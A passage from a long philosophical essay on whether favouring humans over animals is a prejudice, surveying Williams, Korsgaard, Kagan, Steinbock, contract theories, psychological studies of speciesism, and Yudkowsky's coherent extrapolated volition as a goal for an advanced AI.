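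Perhaps rescuers are assuming something about those strangers beyond their being human. The Charleston notes suggest that they would not make the same effort for someone they knew to be in a permanent vegetative state. Similarly, Savulescu says that when doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients with very severe brain damage, we show that we value the capacities that make someone a person rather than the mere fact of being human. Grau replies that removing a tube does not clearly show that nobody values the patient's life. He adds the American philosopher Cora Diamond's 1978 observation that people don't eat their dead. A corpse has no mental capacities, yet people treat it differently because it is human. This is good evidence that being human matters to people in itself, but it does little to show whether being human should outweigh the pain of a living animal.

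Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, also defends Williams. She argues that some critics, including Singer and McMahan, have misunderstood the lecture, and she connects it with his criticisms of moral theory. Williams distrusted attempts to settle moral questions by applying a few general principles, so it would be odd if he had meant "favour your own species" as such a principle. McMahan read the lecture as an argument against vegetarians, partly because of how Williams used to talk about them. But the lecture doesn't argue that people may eat animals. Williams asks what human culture has to do with vegetarianism, and he says that Robert Nozick's argument about whether smarter aliens could eat us is at most an objection to one defence of eating meat. He also says that concern about how people should treat animals is part of a humane outlook. Grau shares Williams's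 view that being human matters morally, and finds the arguments for vegetarianism compelling.

McMahan therefore seems to have misjudged what Williams was trying to do. But McMahan's distinction between helping and harming is still a good objection to anyone who uses species loyalty to justify killing, as the father might be tempted to do.

### Whether being human is an arbitrary line

Savulescu most often objects that species membership is arbitrary. Biologically, he says, being human means being able to interbreed with other humans or having a certain chromosomal structure, and he sees no moral significance in either. He imagines people discovering that half of the human population has always been made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species can't be what they care about.

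Grau answers that the example counts only against the biologist's concept of a species. People had an idea of human beings long before they knew about chromosomes, and by that idea the silicon neighbours would be human. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau credits her with a similar point.

One problem with this answer is that if the silicon neighbours count as human because they have always lived, talked and worked with everybody else, people may be loyal to those who share their way of life rather than to a species. The everyday idea of a human being also carries values, as Grau says, and people have sometimes used it to treat slaves or foreigners as less than human. Williams may have been content to leave the boundary open. In his summary of the lecture, which Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013) reproduces,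 he said that the only way forward was to start from what we care about and consider "who might belong with 'us'". A friendly alien might belong, though it is hard to see how a termite could.

Savulescu also thinks the argument depends on Williams's view that people have only internal reasons, that is, reasons that depend on what they care about. He holds that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whether or not they care. On Williams's view, he says, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau replies that such parents might come to care if they thought about it properly, and would then have had a reason all along. He adds that if some reasons are not internal, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Savulescu would have to show that such reasons favour persons over humans, and Grau finds no argument for this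 in Savulescu's essay. But internal reasons do not favour humans either, because if the daughter cares about pain wherever it occurs, she has an internal reason to spare any creature that feels it.

The dispute about reasons weakens the lecture in one place. Williams treated the claim that something is "simply better" as a leftover from the belief that the universe takes an interest in us. But a moral realist can say that needless pain is simply bad without thinking that the universe cares about it, just as a mathematician can say that seven is prime without thinking that the universe cares about arithmetic. Williams doubted this kind of realism, but the lecture contains little argument against it.

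### Korsgaard's conclusion from the same premise

Christine Korsgaard starts her 2018 book *Fellow Creatures* from much the same place as Williams. She holds that all importance is "tethered", meaning that whatever is important must be important to someone. Coffee matters because it matters to humans, and acorns because they matter to squirrels. In *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) concludes that it makes no real sense to call people more important than other animals, because nobody has a point of view from which they could plausibly rank the creatures to whom things matter. Sebo (2019) explains in a review of the book that humans could be more important than other animals only if they were more important *to everyone*. Humans are obviously not more important to termites, if anything is important to termites at all. Korsgaard writes that humans are not "the universe's darlings",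 which is close to Williams's joke about the universe cheering us on.

Korsgaard notes in *Animal Selves and the Good* that people often defend the claim that humans are more important than other animals by pointing out that nearly everyone would save a human first in an emergency. If importance is tethered, meaning that whatever is important must be important to someone, that choice may show only who is more important to the rescuer.

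Korsgaard also denies that art, music and science make human lives better than animal ones. These things are not good for an animal that can't appreciate them, such as a termite, so its life is no worse without them.

Williams could accept nearly all of this. He never said that humans are more important in an absolute sense, and thought that nobody needed to say it. The shared premise rules out both a scale with humans at the top and one that places a human and a termite level, because there is nobody to draw up such a scale. The premise therefore supports Korsgaard's claim that no creature is more important than another only if she means that the comparison makes no sense, not that all creatures are equally important. This does not yet settle whether the family may use the gas.

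Korsgaard also argues that because people treat what is good for them as good absolutely, they must treat what is good for other animals the same way. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021), she explains that calling something good absolutely means that it is good from everyone's point of view and can be part of a common good that all creatures pursue together, not that it has a "free-floating goodness".

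The father could refuse to take this step. He can want a sound roof because it matters to him, without claiming that it is good from everyone's point of view, including the termites'. It is also hard to see what common good a family and a colony could pursue when the family needs the rafters and the colony eats them. Korsgaard accepts that people cannot treat all animals as their moral standards require, because nature does not readily fit human moral concepts, but she says this does not excuse ruthlessness. She also thinks that what is good for one creature can't be added to what is good for another, so the family could not show that its gains outweigh the termites' losses, and the daughter could not multiply one termite's suffering by a thousand.

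Williams also needs loyalty to the species, which the premise allows but does not support. The premise is equally compatible with loyalty to a smaller group, or with the daughter's wider sympathies, because each of these matters to someone. Anyone who accepts the premise can no longer say that humans simply matter more, or that people who favour humans have overlooked a fact about how much termites matter to the universe.

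### A termite that took its own side

Real termites can't take sides in Williams's sense, because they can't appeal to their species as a reason, but Wilson's civilised termite could. If she announced that her colony needed all the timber in Los Angeles, and that termites mattered more to her than humans did, Williams could not say that she had made a mistake. If "it's a human being" is a reason for him, "it's a termite" can be a reason for her, and neither has to claim that their own species has greater cosmic importance. In discussing aliens who want to eat us, Williams quoted the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacked him was in the right, and that he was also in the right when he struck it down. Williams could likewise defend Los Angeles because its people were his fellow humans.

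Williams could try reasoning with the termite before fighting her. A termite who can argue and keep promises is in the position of his aliens, so the question would no longer be only how humans should treat her. The two might find shared principles or agree to stay out of each other's territory. He could describe to her what it is like for a family to lose its home, if she had any sympathy for creatures that suffer. If she defended the seizure by claiming that humans feel nothing, he could object that she was using a false theory to protect an advantage, as racists have done. If none of this moved her, he could still call her cruel and resist her.

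Singer would have to tell both the termite and the family that similar suffering counts equally in humans and termites. She might reject this principle, but it would at least apply to both sides in the same way. Williams has no such principle to offer her. If a few termites in her colony felt sorry for the family and argued for leaving the houses alone, he would welcome their help, but by his own account their nestmates could fairly ask them which side they were on.

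## Other grounds for putting humans first: capacities, relationships and agreements (1978 to 2026)

Williams thought that "it's a human being" was a reason that needed no further support. Other philosophers have tried to support it or find a better one. Singer had challenged people to name a difference between humans and other animals that would justify giving human interests more weight. In answer, some philosophers point to what humans can do, some to how humans are related to one another, and others to the agreements humans can make.

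The species-overlap argument challenges all of these answers, so termites alone are not enough to test them. Suppose the family in Los Angeles also has a dog, and the daughter has a brother who went too long without oxygen during birth. He enjoys company and music, but he cannot speak, make plans or understand a moral reason. The dog is his equal in most of these respects.

### Responsibility, reciprocity and self-respect

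Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, agreed with Singer that nobody may ignore a being's suffering and that phrases like "intrinsic dignity" cannot replace an argument. But she denied that an animal's suffering counts as much as similar suffering in a human.

Steinbock compared two charities. A Catholic charity that feeds hungry Catholics before other people is looking after its own, which is usually permissible, though people would admire it more if it fed all children in the order they arrived. If Singer is right, a charity that feeds starving children before starving dogs is doing much the same thing, yet hardly anyone would admire it more for feeding children and dogs in the order they arrived. Steinbock doubted that this reaction came only from fondness for her own species, since she might love her dog more than a child she didn't know and still feel obliged to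 feed the child first. She admitted that such feelings don't prove that feeding the child first is right, since Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping a slave escape, but she took them as a reason to look for a justification.

Steinbock argued that three capacities justify putting humans first. Humans are responsible for what they do. They can treat others fairly because they recognise that other people's needs give them reasons to act. They also want self-respect, which includes pursuing their own purposes and not being somebody else's tool. Slavery is therefore an affront to a human being even if the master is kind, whereas a horse cannot feel insulted by being owned. Steinbock required only a minimum of these capacities, so more intelligent people do not count for more than less intelligent ones.

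If rats invade a house and bite the children, nobody can persuade them that they are acting unjustly. Steinbock thought this made it reasonable to give rats a separate and lower status. She still thought their capacity to suffer was some reason to kill them painlessly, if people did not have to sacrifice too much to do so. The same would apply to termites if they can suffer. The father could kill them, but he should pay a little more for a quicker method. Any interest the dog has in its own freedom would count too, but the dog would still rank below a human.

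These capacities seem irrelevant to how much pain matters. People have to use force against a rat because they cannot reason with it, but they cannot reason with a toddler either, and a toddler's pain does not matter less. Steinbock's best answer was that people value human lives for these capacities, and that nobody can exercise them properly while in severe pain.

Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, explains the same fact differently. He agrees that if a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, stopping the human's is more important, but he thinks this is because a toothache also keeps a human from friends, study and work. To remove this difference, he imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe while doing nothing in particular and forget the pain at once. He judges that neither pain matters more. If he is right, human capacities make many pains do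 more harm without making the pain itself count for more, and Singer can accept that. Shelly Kagan, the Yale philosopher whose view Lloyd was criticizing, at first had the same reaction to the stubbed toes. He later told Lloyd that he was inclined to think the human's pain did count for more, though he felt this less strongly than in the toothache case.

The brother has none of Steinbock's three capacities. She doubted that anyone would find a morally relevant difference to justify experimenting on a chimpanzee rather than on a human who was less able to reason. She pointed out that people like the brother depend on others for care, and that we can sensibly think "That could be me" about them but not about a monkey. She conceded that her horror at experiments on such people might not be a moral emotion, but she saw nothing wrong in giving members of one's own species special care. This is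 a reasonable defence of the family's devotion to him, but it rests on his relationship to other people rather than on his capacities.

### Beings that could have been persons

Kagan tried to explain the brother's status without relying on relationships. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) says he had long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but had begun to doubt it. He thinks most people are not speciesists. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of the lecture behind the article, describes his example of Superman. Superman belongs to another species, but nobody considers him less important for that. He matters because he is a *person*, which for Kagan means a being that is self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

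The brother is not a person in this sense, yet most people think he counts for more than the dog. Kagan explains this by pointing out that the brother could have been a person. If his birth had gone smoothly, he would probably have grown up to talk and make plans like his sister, which the dog would never have done however well its birth had gone. Kagan calls beings like the brother *modal persons*, because philosophers use "modal" for questions about what is possible. On his view, persons and modal persons both have a higher status than other animals, including termites. Kagan was not confident that anyone could defend this view adequately, but he thought it deserved more work.

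It is unclear why something that could have happened, but didn't, should affect how much a being counts now. Kagan noted that people reasonably feel more regret about a good thing that nearly happened than about one that was never likely. DeGrazia (2016) accepts this in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*. If his football team loses because the last kick bounces off a post, he regrets it more than if the kicker had missed by a wide margin. But the team gets no points for either kick. The family can likewise regret what happened at the brother's birth without thinking it gives him a higher status.

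Lloyd suggests on Kagan's behalf that bad luck should not be able to take away someone's moral status. He responds with the example of two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born, while the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but this does not entitle her to more help. Lloyd also points out that Kagan lets good luck raise a being's status. Kagan would give a human's status to a dog born, by a genetic fluke, with the mind of a typical human, and he would not lower that status because the dog had merely been lucky. A defender of the appeal to luck therefore has to explain why only good luck can change a being's status.

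The view also has odd results for babies. DeGrazia compares two infants born without cerebral hemispheres, neither of whom can ever be conscious. The first infant's condition was caused by something that went wrong in the womb, and the second's was genetic. If nobody could have existed with different genes, only the first infant could have been a person, so only the first gets the higher status. Few people would treat the two differently. Kagan later said that he was inclined to think people could have had different genes, which would give both infants the same status.

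Kagan's definition of a modal person covers only those who have lost the chance to become persons. McMahan objects, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, that this leaves out healthy newborns, who are not yet persons but still can be. An infant without a working brain would then have a higher status than a healthy one, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. Kagan can avoid this result by counting potential as well, as he did in later work. But then a foetus late in pregnancy might count for more than an adult like the brother, if their mental abilities were similar, because the foetus is closer to becoming a person.

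Counting potential might also raise the status of dogs. McMahan and DeGrazia both imagine a genetic treatment that would gradually turn a dog into a person. Once vets offered it, any ordinary dog that had missed the treatment could have been a person. Kagan replies that possibility comes in degrees, and that today's dogs are only very remotely possible persons. This preserves the ranking for now, but an untreated dog's status would rise as the treatment spread, even though the dog itself had not changed.

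Someone might therefore stop appealing to possibility and say that the brother counts because he belongs to a species whose typical adults are persons. Singer notes in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), his reply to Kagan, that advocates of natural law ethics commonly hold this view. Lloyd tests it by supposing that gene editing has split humanity into two species that cannot interbreed. By coincidence, every child in the next generation of one species has a severe cognitive impairment, while only a few in the other do. If moral status depends on what is typical of the species, two children with the same impairment could differ in status because of how the other children in their species turned out.

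None of this shows that the brother counts for less than other people. But it is hard to find a fact about what he could have been that explains why he doesn't, and *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* expresses doubt that Kagan's supporters will ever have more to offer than the intuition they started with.

### Degrees of moral status

Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) made the idea part of a larger theory in which moral status comes in degrees. He summarises the main argument in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. The features that make a being count morally, such as its capacity for well-being and its ability to pursue goals, come in degrees, so a being that has more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. What the being could become, or could have been, also raises its status.

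Kagan also argues from the common belief that help should go first to those who are worst off. A mouse's life contains far less good than a human's, so if the two had the same status, people would have to help a contented mouse before a poor human. Kagan thinks this is absurd and concludes that animals have weaker claims than humans to a share of what is good. Someone who thinks animals and humans have equal status could instead give up the priority for the worst off and add up everyone's welfare, but Kagan finds this implausible too.

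If status rises with ability, it should also vary among ordinary adults, which almost nobody wants to accept. Kagan replies that moral rules have to suit the people who use them. Nobody could remember a hundred ranks or place each animal correctly, so the best rules would probably have about half a dozen ranks. His example puts persons at the top, then the animals closest to being persons, such as great apes and whales. Dogs, pigs and parrots come next, then rabbits and cows, then fish, reptiles and most birds, and finally insects and spiders. Ordinary adults all share one rank because their differences are too small to matter on this scale. Kagan is unsure where the brother would rank. He might come just below other people, or alongside them if people cannot judge such cases reliably or could not bring themselves to treat him as inferior.

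Kagan thinks that sentience and agency are each enough to make a being count. So a termite that felt nothing might still count if it really pursued goals. It would rank lowest, but even low weights add up across a thousand termites, so their low rank may not by itself justify gassing them. Kagan did not want to excuse what people do to animals, which he called "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

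Sebo, who reviewed the book, admires how Kagan sets out the options but rejects his conclusion. Much of Kagan's case depends on how readers react to simple choices, such as one between a human and a fish. Sebo expects these reactions to be biased, because people underestimate what animals can feel and are aware of how much they would have to change if animals counted for more. He does not think readers can correct for this by giving animals more weight, since the same bias would affect how much weight they add. He would rely more on general principles, including equal consideration of interests. This is sensible, but people also accept that principle partly because it seems right to them.

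Lloyd thinks every theory that ranks humans higher faces a dilemma. If status depends on a being's actual capacities, the brother ranks with the dog. If it depends on something else, such as what he could have been, it is hard to see why that should matter so much. Lloyd instead gives all sentient beings the same status. But he grants that typical humans usually have more at stake in a toothache than people with severe impairments, so a utilitarian who accepts his view should usually treat the sister's toothache before her brother's. Lloyd finds this much easier to accept than the claim that the brother's interests count for less even when he has just as much at stake.

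### Relationships

Sebo suspects that people who think humans have a higher status may be responding to their relationships with other humans rather than to what humans are like. People know more about how to help one another than about how to help a fish, can usually do it more easily, and receive help in return.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2004 that a being's moral claims depend on such relationships as well as on its capacities. She gave the example of a woman with advanced dementia, whose carers would violate her dignity if they left her unwashed and half dressed, even if she didn't notice. A dog suffers no indignity from being without clothes. Similarly, a child who cannot learn to speak is at a serious disadvantage because humans live together by talking, but a parrot that never learns any words is not, because parrots don't need them.

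On this view, the brother has the claims of a full member of human society, however little he understands. The dog has a claim to food and care, because people took its ancestors into their homes and made them dependent. Termites would count as vermin, and Anderson denied that vermin can have a right to be tolerated, because their way of life conflicts with that of humans and they cannot adjust it in return. She even thought people owe it to one another, and to their pets, to drive vermin out of their homes, killing them if necessary.

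McMahan's distinction between helping and harming applies here too, so the family's ties to the brother do not make it permissible to hurt a creature with no such ties. Anderson could answer that a family that may not kill vermin might have to give up its home. That is a good defence of killing termites that would otherwise bring down the roof, but not of choosing a slow method over a quick one. The family would also need to show that paying for repairs instead would be too great a burden.

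*Slandering Speciesism* defends a more general loyalty. It argues that people are bound to other humans because humans are their own kind, not because humans have some impressive quality. Like Williams's loyalty to the species, this gives humans an agent-relative reason to put humans first, and Wilson's civilised termite could have the same kind of reason to put termites first. The argument therefore supports partiality by humans but does not show that humans have a higher value that others must recognise. Steinbock's and Kagan's arguments, if they succeeded, would give even a Martian a reason to put humans first.

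People belong to many groups, so defenders of the view have to explain why species should matter more than being a mammal or a Californian. *Slandering Speciesism* answers that the idea of our species is the most important one for understanding what we are, biologically, psychologically or socially. But a category can explain a great deal about people without giving them duties to everyone in it. Being a mammal explains why people have hair and feed their babies milk, but few people feel loyal to all other mammals for that reason.

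The same work also holds that if some members of another species could make agreements with humans and claims on them, humans would have to treat every member of that species as a moral equal. The termite philosopher would secure equal standing for all her nestmates, including those too young to talk. No nonhuman animal on earth can do this for its species, though *Slandering Speciesism* adds that animals may still be owed a good deal, if less than equality.

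### Agreements

Some philosophers think that morality consists of rules that rational agents would agree to live by. The British philosopher Peter Carruthers used this idea in *The Animals Issue* (1992) to argue that animals have no moral standing, however much they can suffer. He drew on the American philosopher John Rawls, who had imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how rich, talented or healthy they would be. These people would protect the poor and the sick, since they might be poor or sick themselves. But they know that they are rational agents, so they have no such reason to protect dogs or termites.

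Carruthers still thought it wrong to torture dogs. He imagined a woman called Astrid, who leaves the earth for ever in a rocket with her cat and, when she gets bored, ties it up and uses it as a dartboard. Nobody else will ever know, but Carruthers thought she acted wrongly because she showed a cruel character. Kant had given a similar account of cruelty. The usual objection is that throwing darts at a cat is cruel only because the cat's pain matters. Lloyd, criticising Kant, says that gratuitously torturing an animal would be terribly wrong even if it had no effect on the torturer's character.

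In 2007 Carruthers argued that bees and some spiders appear to have simple beliefs and desires and to make plans. He assumed that individual insects nevertheless have no moral claims on people, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a dog has such claims because it has a mind. A contract theory avoids the problem, because neither bees nor dogs can take part in an agreement. But this would not persuade the daughter. If she learned that termites had minds like that, she would probably become less certain that they have no claims.

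The brother and a baby cannot take part in an agreement either. Carruthers gave two reasons for protecting them. First, no sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or a mild impairment from a severe one, so a rule that left some humans out would invite abuse. The line between humans and other animals is much clearer. Second, people love their children and relatives so much that no society could be stable if its rules left them unprotected.

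These are good reasons to have laws that protect every human. But they explain why it is wrong to hurt the brother no better than Carruthers's account explains why cruelty is wrong, because they justify protecting him for other people's sake. They would also justify protecting dogs in any society whose members loved dogs enough. Carruthers could answer that fewer people feel so strongly about animals, and that rules about property and other people's feelings are enough to protect pets. But then the brother's standing would depend on how common such feelings were.

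T. M. Scanlon has a different answer to the problem. His contract theory tests actions by whether people can justify them to one another. In a passage that *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* quotes, he says that being "of human born" is a strong reason to give a being the same status as other humans. He denies that this is a prejudice, because our relation to such beings gives us a reason to make our actions justifiable to them. This protects the brother for his own sake, but it relies mostly on the argument from relationships and little on agreement.

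Mark Rowlands, a Welsh philosopher, argued in the 1990s that the veil of ignorance should also hide a person's species. Rawls hid people's talents because nobody has earned them, and nobody has earned being human either. People who might turn out to be dogs would want rules that protect dogs. If they might turn out to be termites, they would have to give termites a great deal of weight, since there are so many of them. Carruthers objected that such a choice no longer represents an agreement between rational agents. Rowlands seems to assume that animals matter, but anyone who lets the people choosing know that they are human or rational assumes that only such beings need protection. Whoever designs the choice has to decide in advance whose interests it should protect, so it is hard to see how the contract could settle whether termites count.

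### Whether favouring humans must be a prejudice

Even if none of these grounds is adequate, a person who favours humans may not be prejudiced. Like Williams, Kagan contrasts this preference with racism. He argued in 2016 that racists stick to their claims about intelligence or character on evidence they would reject in any other matter, while someone who favours humans may simply find it obvious that it matters whose pain it is. Kagan added that Singer also relies on intuition when he says that the line between sentient and insentient beings is morally important, so Singer's opponents are entitled to rely on intuition too.

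Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, replies that not all intuitions are equally good and, like Savulescu, points out that a racist could make a similar appeal. He adds that equal consideration fits with values people already hold, such as fairness, while the rival principle is a kind of favouritism. Someone who thinks fairness applies mainly among humans will not find this decisive. Hopster's better point is that the intuition favours those who have it, and would do so whether or not it was true. People should therefore examine it with more suspicion than usual, though a belief can suit someone and still be right, such as a tenant's belief that landlords should not evict people without notice.

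*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* offers another defence. It says that a prejudiced belief is one that someone holds irrationally, with disregard for the evidence and from bad motives. It lists leading philosophers on both sides and argues that some of them must be about equally intelligent, well informed and sincere. If two of them recognise each other as equals in these respects, neither can reasonably call the other prejudiced.

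This argument works only if prejudice requires all three faults, although according to the paper it needs only the weaker claim that the three together are enough for prejudice. Many people have held prejudices with the best of intentions, including kindly men who wanted to spare women the strain of voting. The argument also concerns experts who have studied the question for years, so it does not apply to the father if he has never thought about it.

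### What psychologists have found

Psychology can help answer whether people favour humans because of their species, and whether this is related to racism. In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, Caviola reports that he found fewer than 30 psychological publications on the subject from the previous 70 years, compared with almost 3,000 on racism. In 2018, he, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber published five studies using students and people they recruited online. They devised a questionnaire to measure how much a person discriminates by species, and people who took it again four weeks later got similar scores.

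People who scored higher also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia, and lower on empathy and open-minded thinking. Men scored higher than women, but age and education made no difference. High scorers were also more likely to give money to a charity for dogs rather than one for pigs, more willing to spend time helping homeless people than campaigning for chimpanzees' rights, and more inclined to choose a meat snack over a vegetarian one.

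Caviola concludes that beliefs about intelligence and suffering explain only a small part of how people treat animals. In one comparison, people much preferred helping a human with a severe mental disability to helping a chimpanzee, even if they believed that the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. This counts against the idea that people simply go by a being's actual capacities. It is consistent with Kagan's view, since the disabled human could have been a person and the chimpanzee could not. But it is also consistent with a preference for humans as such, so the comparison cannot show which of these explains people's choices.

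*Humans First* (2022), by Caviola and other colleagues, reports six studies with 2,217 participants. Most participants put humans before animals even when told that the animals had equal or better minds. This was also true when the minds described were typical of the whole species, which is harder to reconcile with Kagan's claim that most people really care about persons. Mental capacity still made some difference, but participants thought it mattered more among animals than among humans. Many agreed with the defenders of species loyalty that every species should put its own members first, while some thought that humans were simply worth more.

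Children are less inclined than adults to put humans first. In two studies with 622 participants in all, Matti Wilks, Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom (*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, 2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save when different numbers of humans and of dogs or pigs were in danger. The children often saved several dogs rather than one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They cared less about pigs, but most would still save ten pigs rather than one person. Almost all the adults would save one person rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. Wilks and her colleagues think the strong preference for humans appears late in childhood and people probably learn it from those around them.

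Caviola describes his findings as purely descriptive, but he suggests that the link with racism might make people question whether speciesism is acceptable. The link is weak evidence against speciesism, because two attitudes can go together in many people even if only one is a mistake, and a correlation across a group reveals little about why any particular member holds a view. Hopster thinks such research can help more indirectly, by showing how people come to their beliefs. He discusses the philosopher François Jaquet's argument that people believe in human superiority partly to ease their discomfort about eating meat. If that were the main cause, they would have a reason to trust the belief less, but Hopster does not think Jaquet has shown that it is.

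The results for children do not show that the children are right. A view learned from other people can still be correct, as arithmetic and the idea that strangers have rights show. But the results make it harder to claim that people cannot help putting one human before a hundred dogs. Nobody asked the children about termites. They valued pigs less than dogs, and had presumably heard much more about dogs, so they might have valued insects even less.

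## Human wishes as the goal of an advanced AI (2004 to 2026)

Children and adults disagree about how many dogs are worth one person, and either group might change its mind after learning more. Programmers who wanted to build human values into a very powerful machine would have to decide whose answer to use. If the machine shaped the whole future, a mistake might be permanent for people and for any other creatures that can suffer.

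### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that programmers leave such questions to a *superintelligence*, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. It should work out what humans would want under better conditions and act on that.

In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. The same idea can cover a person's wishes about his own character. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he would be horrified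 by the murder once his hatred had faded, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, applies this to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were the people they hope to be, and had developed together for longer. It would act only where these idealised wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an undated page on a website about AI, gives two examples. Nearly everyone would still object to a machine turning them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping, so it should not interfere with their pizzas.

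Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60 per cent, so agreement here does not mean a majority vote. He also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

Yudkowsky distrusted the alternative, giving the AI a short list of moral principles, because the people who wrote it might be wrong. An example on Arbital is that the ancient Greeks, had they built a superintelligence, might have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle. People today may have similar blind spots. Yudkowsky listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that might one day look as bad as slavery does now. His proposal therefore uses human values as the standard without assuming that human welfare comes first. If people who knew more and had thought longer would agree that a termite's pain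 matters, the AI would act accordingly.

CEV resembles Williams's account of internal reasons, since both depend on what conclusions people could reach from what they already care about. A moral realist could object that even a unanimous, idealised humanity might be wrong. Yudkowsky answered that if some moral argument would convince any human who heard it with an open mind, the idealised humans would accept it too. This answer covers only moral truths that humans could discover, but programmers would presumably also miss any that human nature prevents people from seeing, however long they think.

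### Why the wishes of living humans

The programmers must still choose an *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose idealised wishes the AI works out. Yudkowsky chose all humans alive at the time and gave the programmers no more say than anyone else. To defend this choice, he imagined al-Qaeda terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely did not want to ruin the future. He would advise them not to trust their present morals and to include everyone in the world in the base. They would give him the same advice, since they could hardly expect him to include only Muslims. Each side wants the other to follow a rule that would correct even very deep mistakes.

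Wilson's civilised termite would ask for termites to be included, but real termites and chimpanzees cannot ask. Yudkowsky thought the programmers should start with humans and let the idealised majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. The process was supposed to be able to rewrite its own rules, so it could include other animals later.

Arbital has three replies to people who would include all mammals from the start. One is that the process will correct the omission if it is a mistake. If humans ought to give mammals a say, most people would predictably come to think so, and their idealised wishes would bring it about. If humans ought not to give mammals a say, including them from the start would make an error permanent.

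Another reply is that animals' idealised wishes might be terrible. A person can care about how well a pig's life goes without wanting the pig's values to govern the world. Nobody knows what a pig would want if it were vastly more intelligent. Animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they held absolute power over other, suffering animals.

The remaining reply is political. People disagree about whether animals should be protected from the outset, and the programmers have no special reason to side with either group. If every living person gets an equal share of influence, those who care about animals can use their share to protect them. People may be able to accept this compromise without fighting over who controls the AI. Other mammals do not fund the project, and they can neither withdraw their support nor start a fight if it leaves them out.

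Arbital points out that the replies about correcting mistakes and about terrible wishes would, on their own, also justify excluding nearly all of humanity. Suppose the people building the AI decide to use only their own wishes. They could say that, on reflection, they would realise if everyone else deserved a say, and the AI would then include everyone. They could add that they care about other people's welfare but worry about what those people's idealised wishes might contain. In this argument, human strangers differ from pigs because the builders need the strangers' agreement, or at least have to worry about their anger.

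This is a good reason for a compromise among people who might otherwise fight, but it gives little support to the view that animals have no claim to be in the base. Like contract theories of morality, it has trouble with humans who are as powerless as pigs. Arbital would include babies, members of tribes that have never heard of AI, and frozen people if they can be revived. Its reasons are that ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, that they will be around in the future, that their relatives might take offence, and that a simple boundary is easier to agree on. But a dog will also be around for part of that future, and its owners might also take offence. Of these reasons, only the simplicity of the boundary clearly favours humans.

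Even that reason may not support equal shares for humans. A reader objected in a comment on the page that if the aim is to avoid conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no incentive to fight. Equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of the investors, researchers and regulators who could do most to stop the project. An argument based on who has to agree could therefore favour the powerful over other people, as well as people over pigs.

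### How a minority could protect animals

According to Arbital, animals would probably do reasonably well without a share of their own. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament whose members have limited influence and can use more of it on the questions they care about most.

Suppose a hundred people each have 100 points to divide among many questions, one of which is whether to ban farms on which animals suffer. Ten people strongly favor a ban and spend 60 points each on it, or 600 in total. The other ninety slightly prefer to keep the farms and spend 5 points each, or 450 in total, so the ban passes even though nine people in ten are against it.

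Now suppose that the ninety like the farms more and will spend 12 points each to keep them. Together they spend 1,080 points. The ten have only 1,000 between them, so the ban fails even if they give up everything else they want. The ban also fails if the majority cares as little as before but only four people want the ban, because those four can spend at most 400 points and the other ninety-six spend 480.

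According to Arbital, the result would be more like the first case, because most people would not gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed. This is plausible for deliberate cruelty, but most people who harm animals want something else, such as cheap meat or a sound roof. How hard they would resist a ban depends on whether the AI could give them these things another way. In both cases, the animals' suffering affects the result only through how people feel about it. If the farms held a thousand times as many animals, the totals would be the same unless somebody cared more as a result.

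A parliament also needs a rule for when its members cannot agree. In Bostrom's original version, a member picked at random would become dictator. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, showed that this could be disastrous. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to torment everyone else. If the best outcome is worth 1 point to an ordinary person and torment is worth minus 100, a random dictator gives that person at most a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 point and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100. The average is at best slightly below zero, so ordinary people would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for a promise of no torment. In a 2023 note on the page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use the rule.

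Kinder bargaining rules would not help if most people were content to let others suffer. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people were nice, or would become so after reflection. The rest might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He refused to build in a protection against this because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. He did accept that they could decline to switch the AI on.

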